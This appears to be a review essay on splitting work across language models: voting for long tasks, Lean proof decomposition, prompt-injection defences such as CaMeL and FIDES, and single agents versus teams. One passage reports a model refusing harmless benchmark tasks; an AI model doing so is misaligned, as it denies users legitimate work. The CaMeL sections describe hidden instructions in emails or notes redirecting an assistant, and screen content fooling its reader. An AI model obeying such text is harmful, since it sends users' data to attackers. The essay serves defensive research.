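In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the puzzle to test how long a system of language models can work without a mistake. In an earlier study, leading models had to write out every move in one context. They usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then fell to zero. Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, puts the limit at about eight disks in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

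The researchers' system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the next call starts from there. The prompt doesn't include moves before the previous one, so the prompt for call 900,000 is no longer than the prompt for call 2.

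For each move, MAKER sends the same prompt at least three times to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. MAKER accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It discards responses that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model's response often becomes circular after an early mistake. Roughly 10% of responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

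MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. This was a single run, but it contained more than a million decisions. If errors were independent, the run would be good evidence that fewer than one accepted move in 350,000 is wrong.

### How voting makes a long task reliable

The success rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins with a lead of k, it has n + k votes and the wrong answer has n, for some number n. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The result is an equally long vote that the wrong answer wins. The original has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n and the reversed version has probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k), so the original is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio doesn't depend on n, so it also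 gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. As a probability:

P(move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

A task of s moves succeeds only if every move is right:

P(task) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

This is Meyerson and colleagues' formula for one move per call. The table applies it to 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required | Success at 99% accuracy per vote | Success at 99.9% accuracy per vote | Average votes per move at 99% |
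|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | Almost 0% | 35.0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 33.9% | 99.9% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.9% | 4.1 |

At 99% accuracy, the wrong answer wins the vote on about one move in 970,000 with a required lead of three, and one in 96 million with a lead of four. Raising the lead from three to four therefore raises the chance of solving the puzzle from about 34% to about 99%. A lead of three was enough for GPT-4.1 mini because its accuracy was closer to 99.9%. The first row also shows that splitting the task wouldn't have been enough without voting, since even at 99.9% accuracy, a million separate calls would almost certainly include a mistake.

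The cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. To reach a target success rate t, the lead has to be at least

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p)

rounded up, and it rises with the logarithm of s. The average number of votes per move is about k / (2p − 1), so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. For a 95% chance of success at 99% accuracy, a million moves require a lead of four and a billion moves require a lead of six. The billion-move task is about 950 times as long and costs about 1,400 times as much.

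Giving each call several moves makes voting less efficient, because two answers count as the same only if every move matches. With m moves per call, the cost formula contains the factor 1 / p^(m−1), which grows exponentially with m. Meyerson and colleagues use this to argue for the smallest possible pieces, but the argument is strong only against very long pieces and weak against pieces of ten moves. At 99% accuracy, the formula gives a cost 9% higher for ten moves per call than for one, about twice as high for 100, and 17,000 times as high for 1,000. It also leaves out the cost of rereading the instructions for every call, which longer pieces would reduce.

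### When the votes aren't independent

The calculation assumes that every move is equally easy and that votes on the same move fail independently. In an early test that ran 10,000 positions twice, no position produced an error both times, which supports the assumption. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The position listed the disks on a peg from bottom to top, starting with disk 14 and ending with disk 2. Several responses treated disk 14 as the top disk and put disk 13 on it.

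Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than not. Suppose the right answer to some move gets only 40% of the votes and one wrong answer gets the rest. The right answer then wins 23% of the time if voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, and 16% if the lead must be four, so stricter voting makes the result worse. One such move among a million would probably ruin the solution. Discarding long or badly formatted responses reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, and Meyerson and colleagues think this mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy. They suggest that rewording the prompt between votes could make errors more independent.

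### What the puzzle doesn't test

Each Hanoi move depends on the one before, as in the Minecraft crafting tasks where teams of agents did badly. MAKER avoids that loss because each step passes on everything the next one needs. Three short lists give the position of every disk, one more gives the previous move, and nothing else in the history affects what to do next. In most long tasks, 20 numbers can't capture everything that matters about the work so far.

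Meyerson and colleagues also chose the split, and they gave every call the strategy to test whether models can carry out a plan separately from whether they can find one. They note that the models often suggested this strategy themselves. They also acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle. The models had no tools in these tests, so the result doesn't show that a split system would beat one agent that can write and run code. The unsplit results came from the earlier study, whose models didn't have the benefit of voting.

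A person can check in seconds whether a single move follows the strategy, but this doesn't check the strategy itself. The strategy in the prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, it would take the whole stack to the second peg instead of the third. Every move would be legal and follow the instructions, so every check would pass. Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny, narrowly defined steps make AI systems easier to audit and control. That is plausible for errors within a step, but they didn't test it, and someone still has to check the strategy.

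In a preliminary extension, the models found the split themselves. One call divided a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and described how to combine the answers. Other calls voted on the proposed splits and the results. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This goes a step beyond the puzzle, but long multiplication still has known procedures, several of which are taught in schools. Neither the paper nor Cognizant reports a test on a task with no known procedure. The company describes MAKER's achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names creative reasoning as the next step.

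### A lemma as a complete interface

Formal proofs allow a test on harder problems, where finding the plan is much of the work. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. *SCOPE* (2026) describes it as having a small trusted kernel, the part of the program that checks whether each step follows from the rules. A mistake in any other part of the software can't make the kernel accept a false proof.

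Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One lemma is that n² + n is even when n is even, and another is that it is even when n is odd. Every whole number is even or odd, so the main proof can apply one of the two lemmas to any n. A person or model can prove the first lemma without knowing about the second or the theorem, because the lemma's statement specifies what kind of number n is, what to assume about it and what to prove.

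In Lean, the author can write the main proof before anyone has proved the lemmas. The word "sorry" stands in for each missing proof, and Lean checks that the theorem would follow if the lemmas were true. Provers then work on the lemmas separately. When they finish, their proofs replace the placeholders and Lean checks the whole file. Another command lists what the theorem depends on, which would reveal a leftover placeholder.

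This removes the main danger in the canteen example, where each day's menu could pass its check while the week's plan failed. In Lean, recombining the pieces is itself a proof, which the kernel checks like any other. A false lemma has no proof, and a lemma that lacks an assumption either can't be proved or can't be used in the main proof. A bad split can therefore waste a great deal of computation, but it can't produce a wrong theorem that passes the check.

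Exact checking also removes the weakness that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found in long arguments judged by people. A Lean proof can need thousands of steps and remain reliable. The kernel can check a long proof as a whole, so splitting is mainly useful for finding the proof.

### Why checked pieces are easier to find

Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and a model has a 20% chance of proving each one per attempt. If it writes the whole proof at once, all ten parts have to succeed together, which happens about once in ten million attempts. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the system keeps those that pass, it needs five attempts per lemma on average, or 50 short attempts in total. This assumes that someone has already chosen the right ten lemmas.

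Voting would be much less useful here because, at 20% accuracy, the same wrong answer might come up often enough to win the vote. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy", meaning it relies on repeated random attempts. With a proof checker, one correct attempt is enough, because the checker can verify it with certainty.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) applied this approach in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, wrote the main proofs with placeholders for the proofs of the lemmas. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, then tried to prove each lemma, using the earlier lemmas as assumptions. The researchers collected hundreds of problems that the small model had failed to prove in one attempt at the whole but proved when it worked through every lemma.

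The researchers used miniF2F, a set of 488 formally stated mathematics problems, many from school competitions. The two models solved 220 of the 244 problems in one half of the set. A prover with 671 billion parameters then made up to 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24 and solved two. These results make the split look better than it was, because the researchers also used these 244 problems and their lemmas for training.

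Ren and colleagues then trained the large prover on the recombined proofs, together with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about how to divide them. The finished prover plans its lemmas and writes the entire proof in one context, so the work no longer has to be split between models. Early in its training, the researchers penalised proofs that left out a planned lemma, which improved accuracy on theorems that need many steps. On the other half of miniF2F, which was held out of training, the prover solved 82.4% of problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192.

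### Experiments that switch the splitting off

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. It describes a system with two models. A specialised prover first makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If they all fail, a general model writes an ordinary mathematical proof and turns it into a main proof with lemmas. The prover then makes four attempts at each lemma. If a lemma remains unproved, the general model checks whether it is true and properly stated. It may then send the main proof back for revision, write its own short proof of the lemma, or split the lemma further.

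Without any splitting, the system solved 75% of the miniF2F test problems. With up to two levels of lemmas it solved 98.4%, and with up to three it solved 98.7%. In another version, the general model wrote no short proofs, so the specialised prover had to prove all the lemmas. This version needed more levels but did comparably well, so the gain didn't depend only on the general model's proofs.

The comparison doesn't use equal budgets, because the 75% comes from the prover alone with only four attempts. The table adds results for the same prover with far more attempts, and for Hilbert with different general models dividing the theorems.

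| System | miniF2F test problems | PutnamBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Prover alone, 4 attempts | 74.6% | Not reported |
| Prover alone, 8,192 attempts | 92.2% | Not reported |
| Prover alone, correcting its own errors | 92.6% (1,024 attempts) | 13.4% (184 attempts) |
| Hilbert, divided by gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| Hilbert, divided by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | Not reported |
| Hilbert, divided by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 70.0% |

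Hilbert's gain on miniF2F shrinks from about 25 points to less than 7 when it is compared with the strongest version of the prover alone. Hilbert failed on 2 of the 244 problems, compared with about 18 for the prover alone. The gain is far larger on PutnamBench, a set of 660 harder problems from a competition for university students, but the prover alone made only 184 attempts there.

A rough count of tokens suggests that computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Hilbert solved 98.4% of the miniF2F test using the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover in a mode that writes proofs without reasoning first. The prover alone solved 75.0% with 8,192 attempts per problem. Ren and colleagues report an average of 443 tokens per attempt in this mode, so the prover used about 3.6 million tokens on each problem it failed. Hilbert used an average of 2.2 million on the problems it had to divide, although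 the hardest took 27 million. But most of Hilbert's tokens came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger and more expensive model.

Varambally and colleagues also cite results that keep the model fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone, proved 49.1% of the problems in the miniF2F test set with 16,384 attempts per problem. Delta Prover used the same model and the same number of calls, but divided proofs into subgoals and repaired them in response to Lean's error messages, and it proved 95.9%. Of these results, this comparison comes closest to an equal budget, although it doesn't separate the effect of dividing a proof from the effect of repairing it.

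The large gains from splitting in 2025 may not carry over to current provers, because newer models may need the split less. WybeCoder's mixed results with subgoals suggest that whether a split helps depends on the model, even when the pieces are stated exactly.

### The model that chooses the lemmas

Hilbert's PutnamBench results show that performance depends heavily on the quality of the split. With the same prover and procedure, the system solved 462 problems when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the general model and 88 when gpt-oss-120b was. The system did no better with gpt-oss-120b than the prover did alone, even though the model could request any number of lemmas and Lean checked every one. The general models also wrote some of the short proofs, so the gap doesn't come entirely from their choice of lemmas.

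An exact interface would protect a weak supervisor of stronger models from false results, but it wouldn't help with finding a useful split.

The search for lemmas can also take far more computation than any single proof. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a system that, for the hardest problems, first proposes 5,000 possible facts. For a problem about an unknown function, it might propose that the function always increases or that it repeats. It tries to prove or disprove each one, and after several days it has a few thousand proved facts. It then uses a few hundred of the most promising in the main proof. The facts that were hardest to prove were often the crucial ones, so a system that kept only the easy lemmas would probably fail.

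The system's prompts can include earlier proofs, failed attempts and hints in ordinary language, as well as the statement of the lemma. The statement is enough to check a proof, but the other context can help a model find one.

ByteDance's system proved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, one of them with a separate program for geometry. Two of the five required the search through thousands of facts. On a 2022 Olympiad problem, the system found a proof with a budget equivalent to 64 to 256 attempts when it repeatedly corrected its work using Lean's error messages, but needed 8,192 attempts without correction. ByteDance doesn't report a test without the lemmas on an equal budget, so these results can't show how much the lemmas contributed. A successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), targets undergraduate mathematics.

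*Aristotle* (2025) also uses ordinary mathematical reasoning to divide problems into lemmas, and it performed at gold-medal level on the same Olympiad. It builds a proof one step at a time, whereas ByteDance's system writes a whole proof and then revises it. The two did about equally well, and each approach has led at times on other benchmarks. Dividing a problem into lemmas therefore seems to matter more than whether the model writes the proof in small steps.

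*Gödel's Poetry* (2025) treats its team's and Hilbert's separate decisions to use repeated splitting as support for the method. That support is modest, because both teams could build on the same earlier research. *MechMath* (2026) splits more selectively. A model writes the whole proof, and the system substitutes placeholders only for the parts that Lean rejects. It then proves each missing part as a separate lemma and puts it back. The parts that already work stay in their original context, so the drawbacks of splitting are limited to the parts where the whole attempt failed.

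### The labour of formalising

Someone has to write the theorem in Lean before any of these systems can start. *SCOPE* notes that most work on proofs and verified programs assumes that a formal statement already exists, or that the system works in the checker's language or gets direct feedback from the checker. The benchmark scores therefore don't account for the work of writing the formal statement.

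Stating problems formally is difficult even for school mathematics. Ren and colleagues kept 15 of 60 problems from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination after leaving out geometry, combinatorics and counting, which can be cumbersome to express in Lean. ByteDance built a separate geometry program because Lean didn't support geometry well enough. The program solved that year's Olympiad geometry problem in two seconds, but only after a person had formulated the problem for it.

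Writing a proof in Lean is also harder for a model than writing it in English. Varambally and colleagues cite a study in which people judged that general models solved about 83% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language. Hilbert solved 70% with formal proofs. The models differ, so the 13-point gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost by requiring a formal proof. However, Lean can check Hilbert's 462 proofs without anyone reading them, while people had to read and grade the ordinary-language answers. Human judges also had to mark the ordinary-language solutions with which Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad.

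Ren and colleagues' comparison on the 15 examination problems supports the same conclusion. Working in ordinary language, DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to eight. The 671-billion-parameter prover, which was given the right answers, proved six of the 15. Finding an answer is a different task from proving one, but the result suggests that models could reason about more problems than they could formalise.

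### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses what its author meant. Subtraction is a common trap, because in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a smaller one gives 0. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) mentions this rule when discussing a proof its model found for an Olympiad problem. Varambally and colleagues list it among the common reasons for incorrect lemmas.

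Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero. A programmer using Lean represents money as natural numbers and states that the balance minus the withdrawal is always at least zero. For a balance of £30 and a withdrawal of £50, Lean calculates 0, so the statement holds. A model could immediately write a valid proof of it, but the real software might still pay out the £50.

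Well-known benchmarks also contain statements that need correcting. Ren and colleagues started from another team's revised version of miniF2F and made three more revisions. The problems in miniF2F are short and many research groups have used them, whereas a specification for a large program is longer and far fewer people will read it.

A misstated lemma does less harm than a misstated theorem. The main proof can use a lemma only as it is written, so a lemma that differs from what was intended doesn't invalidate the theorem. The reviewer therefore has to understand the theorem and the definitions it relies on, but none of the lemmas. For an Olympiad problem, that may mean reading a few lines instead of a proof of more than 1,000 lines.

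## Assistants that separate planning from reading untrusted text

Lean can safely accept a proof from an untrusted source. An AI assistant that reads email or web pages also depends on untrusted sources, and it has to use the information in them without following any instructions they contain. But a language model receives the user's request and the email in one stream, and no known method makes it reliably follow instructions in one part and ignore them in another. If someone hides an instruction in an email, the assistant may carry it out as if it came from the user. This is called prompt injection.

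Developers can train models to resist instructions hidden in untrusted text, or filter those instructions out, but some still get through. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that catching 99% of them isn't enough, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. He is more hopeful about CaMeL, which splits the assistant's work so that an ordinary program can check every action (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

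### How CaMeL carries out a request

Suppose a user writes, "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" and adds that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL gives this request to a planning model, which sees the available tools but not the notes. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python:

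1. Find the notes from the last meeting.
2. Ask the reading model which document Bob requested.
3. Ask the reading model for Bob's email address.
4. Fetch the document.
5. Send it to that address.

The reading model, a second language model, receives the notes but has no tools. It can only return a value in the form the program specifies, such as an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the steps and stores the values without passing them to the planning model. An instruction hidden in the notes therefore can't add a sixth step.

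The notes could still change a value. If they mislead the reading model into returning a stranger's address, step 5 would send the document there. Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023, and he credits the CaMeL researchers with finding this flaw in his design. In their solution, the interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.

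Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions that run when the program calls a tool. A policy might allow the email if the address is in the user's trusted contacts, and otherwise require the user's approval. These checks protect the values that actions use, in addition to the protection the split gives the list of actions. Neither prevents mistakes made without an attack, such as the reading model picking the wrong document to send Bob when the notes mention two.

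The split can also improve privacy. Extracting a value is easier than writing a plan, so a small reading model could run on the user's own computer, and the company that provides the planning model would never see the notes.

### When the right plan depends on the text

CaMeL can handle some requests whose outcome depends on what the text says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a calendar event created if one of three emails contains a meeting request. The planning model can write a program in advance that covers both cases. The program uses the reading model to check the emails for a request, and creates the event only if the model finds one.

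Another example, "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", is much harder. Suppose one item on the list is to pay the plumber if the invoice matches the quote. An ordinary assistant would read this, find the two documents, compare them and make the payment. CaMeL's planning model has to write the program before the system reads the list. It can include steps for likely items, such as sending a message, but nothing in the request calls for a search for a plumber's quote, so the program has no steps for that item.

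Showing the list to the planning model would solve this but would also bring back the original danger. If other people can add to the list, the model may not be able to tell from the text alone which items the user wants done. The user has asked the assistant to take instructions from the data, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

How often this happens depends on the work. AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that the right actions or answer depend on the data in about 20 of them. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six that require the assistant to change its plan partway through. The counts probably differ because Costa and colleagues also include tasks like the calendar request, where the planning model can foresee the possibilities.

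Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes fixed plans look better than they are. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes outside text with instructions the assistant needs. For example, a checkout page may tell the customer to log in first. Assistants using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended assistant. Because all the tasks were of this kind, the results don't show how many fewer tasks an assistant would complete with CaMeL in ordinary use.

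### Losses from the split and losses from the policies

Costa and colleagues measured the two kinds of loss separately with FIDES, a related system they built at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES hides untrusted results from the planning model. The model can inspect them, but the policies then restrict what it may do next. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o without attacks.

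| Domain | Tasks that depend on the data | Ordinary assistant | FIDES without policies | FIDES with policies | Ordinary assistant with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 75.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 37.0 |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 |
| Banking | 44% | 98.8 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 43% | 93.3 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 20.0 |

The split lowered the average score across the four domains by 24 points, and the policies lowered it by about 11 more. The split lowered scores most in banking and Slack, where more tasks depend on the data. Much of this loss occurred because GPT-4o didn't use the reading model consistently. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the split lowered the score by only 6.3 points. Many of the losses from the policies were deliberate, since several banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions.

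Policies reduced task completion far more without the split. The ordinary assistant's average fell from 84% to 42%, because one untrusted email in its context was enough to block many later actions. With policies on, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary assistant, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. The ordinary assistant did better only in travel, where the policies allow many actions even after it has read untrusted text.

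Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful attacks on the ordinary assistant and 21 on FIDES without policies. With policies, no attacks succeeded on either system. The policies provided the security, and the split recovered some of the usefulness they took away. Splitting would reduce accuracy for a developer who could do without policies but would usually improve it for one who needs them.

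### Newer models, and teams of assistants

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which a coordinator assigns work to specialised agents, each running CaMeL. They used newer models and no policies, so the losses come from the split. One benchmark has 112 usable tasks about industrial equipment, and the other divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents. Without CaMeL, the teams did about as well on AgentDojo's tasks as single assistants. With CaMeL, a team may lose more performance than a single assistant would, because each agent has to plan without seeing the data.

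Running CaMeL in each agent also leaves a security gap, because the coordinator can copy untrusted text into a request to another agent, whose planning model then treats it as an instruction from its user. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, closes this gap by passing such text only as a stored value that the next planning model can't see. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Equipment, no CaMeL | Equipment, CaMeL in each agent | Equipment, multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, no CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL in each agent | AgentDojo tasks, multi-CaMeL |
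|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

Running CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by an average of 22 points on the equipment tasks and 24 on AgentDojo's. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less. GPT-5.5's results support this, but Fable 5 lost 21 points on the equipment tasks, about the same as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fable 5's AgentDojo scores are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks with no refusals, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with it, a difference of three tasks.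 The researchers describe multi-CaMeL's additional loss as modest, but it averaged 9 points on AgentDojo's tasks.

Most failures happened because an agent committed to its plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a result showed that another step was necessary, but the program didn't include it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find the exact data and returned something close. If the coordinator asks for a machine's June readings and gets May's, a program written in advance may calculate with them anyway, whereas a model reading the reply might notice the wrong month.

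A plan can also fail if a tool's description leaves out its output format. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the exact format of every output to the tool descriptions. Incomplete interfaces cause the same problem in other split systems, but here a developer can fix it once for each tool.

The gain in security also varied between models. Attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of trials without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so in this test CaMeL made it less useful without measurably improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work, and cite a large public competition in which every leading model failed at least sometimes. For a model as resistant as GPT-5.5, the main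 argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

### Assistants that operate a screen

An assistant that clicks and types on a computer normally looks at the screen before every action. The phone system that Favreau and colleagues tested separates planning from acting, but its deciding agent still sees the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) instead had the planning model write the entire plan without seeing the screen. The plan is a program that, at each stage, has a reading model describe the screen, checks the description against what the planning model expected, and then chooses an action. If a cookie banner is visible, for instance, the program closes it before continuing.

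Plans for the screen tasks had to cover many more possibilities than those for AgentDojo. They averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches in AgentDojo. About half of each screen-task plan never ran. On 60 tasks, the instructions to observe and check before acting raised the success rate with three attempts from 18% to 58%.

The table covers only the tasks that each assistant completed without CaMeL, and shows how many it still completed with CaMeL. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work.

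| Assistant | Completed without CaMeL | Still completed, one attempt | Still completed, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

Foerster and colleagues' main claim is that CaMeL retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, based on the best of five attempts. Five attempts would help a user only if something could identify the successful one, and some failed attempts might already have changed files or sent messages. With one attempt, Claude retained 28% of its performance. This comparison somewhat understates how much performance CaMeL retains, because an assistant that completed a task once might not do so again even without a defence. But the researchers also limited the undefended assistants to 15 steps, which kept Claude well below its published score.

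They also report that CaMeL improved the small model UI-TARS by up to 19%. This figure compares the best of three attempts with CaMeL to what appears to be a single attempt by UI-TARS alone. On the 339 tasks with automatic scoring, UI-TARS completed 60 alone, 51 with CaMeL in one attempt, and 77 with CaMeL in three attempts. With CaMeL, UI-TARS also had plans from a much stronger model, so the gain doesn't show that the split itself helped.

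CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended assistant. A version based on FIDES, which called the planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many. On the same 60 tasks, the FIDES version completed 33% in one attempt and 67% in five, about the same as CaMeL. The extra calls therefore brought no clear benefit, probably because the planning model still couldn't see the screen.

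The protection is also weaker on a screen. Misleading content can't add new actions, but it can make the reading model describe the screen falsely, and the program then takes the wrong branch. Policies help little because the program has only the click's coordinates, and the same click might close a banner or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues had other models check the descriptions, but this didn't reliably prevent the problem, and stricter checks interfered with ordinary tasks.

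### Writing policies and approving actions

Even when an assistant's tools are clearly defined, someone has to write and maintain the policies, which the CaMeL researchers acknowledge is a burden on users. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about such rules. An email policy has to specify which recipients are trusted and which documents each may read, and both can change when someone joins a project or leaves a company.

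Developers would also like to check before running a plan whether it could break a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python makes this difficult because a program's behaviour can depend on details known only when it runs. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify plans in advance. Even a verified plan depends on correct tags, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data. For example, if an untrusted yes-or-no answer determines which value the program chooses, that value may still be tagged as trusted.

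When a policy can't settle whether an action is safe, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it. But people who see too many of these requests may start accepting them without reading, and so let unsafe actions through. The CaMeL researchers call this problem user fatigue.

One response is to choose plans that need fewer approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring the total number of approvals on completed tasks and the share of tasks an assistant can complete within a given number of approvals. Two assistants with the same success rate can differ greatly on these measures. In the request about Bob, a plan that takes his address from the user's contacts might need no approval, while one that takes it from the meeting notes would need approval. The measures assume that the user approves every harmless action, so they can't show whether a tired user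 would notice a harmful one.

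## When one agent with the full context wins, and when it stops winning

CaMeL's planning model loses accuracy because it commits to a program before seeing the data. Tran and Kiela argue more generally that a single agent with the full context should do at least as well as a team, because agents that work from each other's messages can't have more information than it does. But their proof depends on a premise that doesn't hold for current models.

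### Why a message can't add information

Let Y be the correct answer to a question. C is the single agent's full context, including the question and its reasoning so far, and M is the set of messages that a team's later agents work from. The argument has four parts:

1. The team computes M from C. A message can summarise or reorganise C, but it contains no other evidence about Y.
2. Computing M from C can't add information about Y. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y.
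3. The lowest error rate anyone could achieve from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M, or P(C) ≤ P(M).
4. A single agent that uses C perfectly achieves P(C), so no team working from M can beat it.

The third part follows because a single agent could imitate the team. If a team answers 80% of questions correctly from its messages, an agent with C could write itself the same messages, choose an answer in the same way, and also get 80%.

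A message loses nothing if it keeps everything relevant to the answer, but it can be hard to know what is relevant. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example that amounts to tossing three coins and asking whether the number of heads is odd. No single toss looks important, but a summary that leaves one out reveals nothing about the answer.

The first premise fails if the team has evidence that the single agent lacks, such as the results of a search that only one team member ran. Researchers can prevent this by giving the single agent the same documents and tools.

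In practice, models don't use their context perfectly. RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the debate experiments, contains all the information needed to work out its prime factors, but nobody has found them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the inequality applies to an ideal reader, whereas a real model can improve by doing more computation on the same text. Exchanging messages is one way to do that computation, so we can't use the inequality to tell which system is more accurate for the same number of tokens.

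Tran and Kiela extend the argument to an agent that effectively uses only a degraded version of its context, C′. By the inequality, neither C′ nor M can contain more information than C, but either could contain more than the other. Suppose an agent with 100 pages overlooks the one relevant line, while a worker with ten pages copies it into a message. M then contains information that C′ lacks.

### Single agents and teams with equal thinking budgets

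Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several facts, using the FRAMES dataset and the MuSiQue questions with four linked steps. They ran Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each system had a budget of thinking tokens, which covers intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while each team divided it among its members.

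There were five kinds of team:

- In a sequential team, a planner divides the question into ordered steps, one worker does each step, and a final agent writes the answer.
- In a parallel team, workers do separate subtasks at the same time, and a final agent combines their results.
- In a role team, two solvers, a fact finder and a sceptic all consider the whole question.
- In a debate, two agents answer independently and criticise each other's answers, and a judge chooses between them.
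- In an ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two question sets.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
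| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

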